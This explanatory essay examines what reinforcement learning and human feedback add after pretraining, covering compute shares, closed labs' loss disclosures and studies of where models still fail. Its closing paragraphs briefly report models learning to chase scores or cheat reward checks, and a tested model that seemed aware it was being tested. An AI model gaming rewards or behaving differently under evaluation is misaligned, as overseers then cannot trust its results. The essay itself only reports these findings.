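Reinforcement learning can still add a good deal at the end of training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trained the model further on five sets of tasks built by experts, one set at a time. The software tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Training on single requests with complicated constraints raised its score on a test of longer conversations by 8.3 points. The experts contributed by building the tasks, and nobody had to choose between pairs of answers.

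The report on the model's predecessor, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes training on verifiable rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning, followed by RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) instead puts RLHF before reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks.

These stages also contain less human judgement than their name suggests. Lambert notes that much of the feedback in today's RLHF comes from AI. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes scoring answers with a reward model that writes out its verdicts. Automatic rewards have also spread to areas that RLHF used to cover. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes chat and safety in its verifiable-reward stage, alongside mathematics and code.

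### How much computing each stage takes

The most complete public accounts of training are for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured how many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) each part of its training took. The shares below are for the final training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

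| Stage | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 1,050,000 | 86% |
| Mid-training, long-context training and supervised fine-tuning | about 71,000 | 6% |
| Preference training (DPO) and verifiable rewards | 96,561 | 8% |

Training with verifiable rewards used nearly all of the energy counted in the last row. Generating attempts for that stage took 87% of the row's energy, which leaves less than 1% of the whole run's energy for preference training.

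Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing time because the model has to write out its attempts one token at a time. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, while the reinforcement learning updates used about 19 billion, or 0.3% as many. But the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the processors that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for attempts to finish. The developers later ran this stage for longer, on 224 GPUs for about 28 days. Lambert reports that the model was still improving when they had to stop.

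A training stage can contribute a lot while using a small share of the computing. Training with verifiable rewards used less than a tenth of the total, yet it improved instruction-following by 8 to 13 points and complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points over the model that had just finished preference training. Preference training could likewise matter more than its 1% share. But a developer who expected much greater ability from more of it would have enough computing to do ten times as much, and in the published recipes, developers have expanded training with verifiable rewards instead.

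### What the closed developers disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stronger models than these and publish much less about how they train them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

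Both were discussing how to slow AI development safely, but their numbers also show how much ability models gain after pretraining. The table's figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
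|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning and concludes that loss gives a "lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

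The 22 points can't all be credited to verifiable rewards. Kaplan describes the reinforcement learning stage as training models to be helpful and honest as well as to solve science problems and write code, and the figures don't separate the effects of the two. But GPT-4o was already a polished assistant trained on human preferences, so the gains in o1 and o3 probably didn't come mainly from matching those preferences better.

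Pretraining has started to matter more again. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's curve that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. He thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and the index rose from 169.9 to 179.4. Lambert's rule of thumb is that the base model sets the ceiling and later training moves the model toward it. He leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning also teaches new abilities.

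These disclosures leave out most of the training recipe. Anthropic has said its redactions in METR's assessment were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company has begun to publish some measures, including how it allocates computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Google had not released a comparable loss curve when Mowshowitz called on it to do so on 30 November. Even developers who release their models can be secretive about data. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-V4's technical paper has more than 50 pages but only two paragraphs on its training data. Outsiders cannot work out from any of this how much preference training contributed to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

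### Better methods and more experiments

Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That limit is about 300 times the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

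Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. For Olmo, experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the GPU-hours overall and 97% of those spent on preference training. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs account for only 10–23% of research computing at three major AI companies.

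On Kaplan's account, recent gains have come mainly from better training methods, and finding them takes a great deal of computing power for experiments. More human feedback on a model's answers wouldn't supply better methods unless RLHF produced a model that could do the research, which is the indirect reading of "by itself".

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a regularly updated page, gives a reason to doubt that AI assistance with research is already driving the latest acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup might be the same gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning, reached a year later. In that case, METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration would be too high. Both explanations could be partly right,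 since AI assistance might have helped Anthropic improve its reinforcement learning.

### What a model uses after training

A trained model can do more if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as reasoning models do. Lambert describes a roughly logarithmic return, in which each doubling of the text generated adds about the same number of points to the score. Going from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes sixteen times as many extra tokens. Training with verifiable rewards made the popular form of this method work. Ordinary raters might have held it back, because they probably prefer a direct solution to a meandering one.

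Models can also do better by making several attempts at a task. NVIDIA ran copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super in parallel on the same task and had the model check the results. This raised its score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on a set of software projects. This method is closer to best-of-n sampling than to a team that divides up the work. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem may have been more like a team, but without a matching run by a single agent, outsiders can't tell how much using many agents helped.

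Tools give a model information its parameters can't hold, such as this morning's prices or the exact output of a program. The model has to learn when and how to use these tools. Reinforcement learning with simulated tools raised Nemotron 3.5 Bolt's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, from about 48 to 56. With further training, the model completed more parts of the tasks, but its official score, which requires passing a threshold, stopped rising.

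A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it remembers what it worked out in an earlier session only if software saves notes and adds them to later prompts. A very long input can partly substitute for this memory, but a model's ability to use one is fragile. Nemotron's score on a test with million-token inputs fell to 33.5 after its software training, and bringing it back to 81.0 took another 9 billion tokens of training.

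Continual learning would go further by updating the model's parameters as it works. A person who joins a laboratory gets better at its particular problems for years, and much of what she learns never goes into her notes. An AI system that had to match her in practically every field would need some equivalent way to learn. Human feedback could mark which experiences were worth learning from, but developers would still need a method that adds new skills without damaging old ones. Nemotron's trouble with long inputs shows how easily that damage happens.

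### What is still missing

Benchmarks are a poor guide to what models still can't do, because models now do so well on them. The research group Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% under Epoch's marking scheme. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

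These results come from one organisation, Epoch, grading the kind of work it does itself, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. Still, the faults are familiar, and more human feedback could plausibly fix them, because Epoch's graders could see what was wrong. People would have to do much of the judging, since no program can check whether a report leads with the right finding, and models that overrate their own work would judge it badly.

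A model's tendency to reuse old ideas is harder to fix with human feedback. Raters can reward an original research plan only if the model sometimes proposes one, and if they rate it before anyone has tried it, they are judging it without knowing whether it works.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a paper by Google researchers, looks for model failures on 544 questions, built around 136 originals, that people find easy. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

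The result is less damning when compared with human scores. Four people answered each original question without tools. They were right 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers dropped every question that more than one of them missed, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. There is no human figure to compare with the 86%, because each person answered a question only once. Someone who was right on 90.8% of independent tries would get four in a row right only 68% of the time, but real mistakes tend to repeat, so the true figure would be higher.

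Reinforcement learning should be good at reducing inconsistency, since its most reliable effect is to turn occasional success into regular success. But these questions have known answers, so developers can check responses automatically and don't need people's preferences. The visual errors probably need something else, such as better training on images. A rater can mark a model's count of the chairs in a photograph as wrong, but that won't help much if the model can't distinguish the chairs.

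People may be more useful for finding faults in the automatic rewards. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan warns that a mistake in even one reward can teach a model to chase scores. Someone who reads what the model did can object to a solution that passed the check by cheating, if they recognise the cheat.

The base model may affect how well such corrections carry over to new situations. Anthropic gave four Claude models later training at the same time, and those with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.
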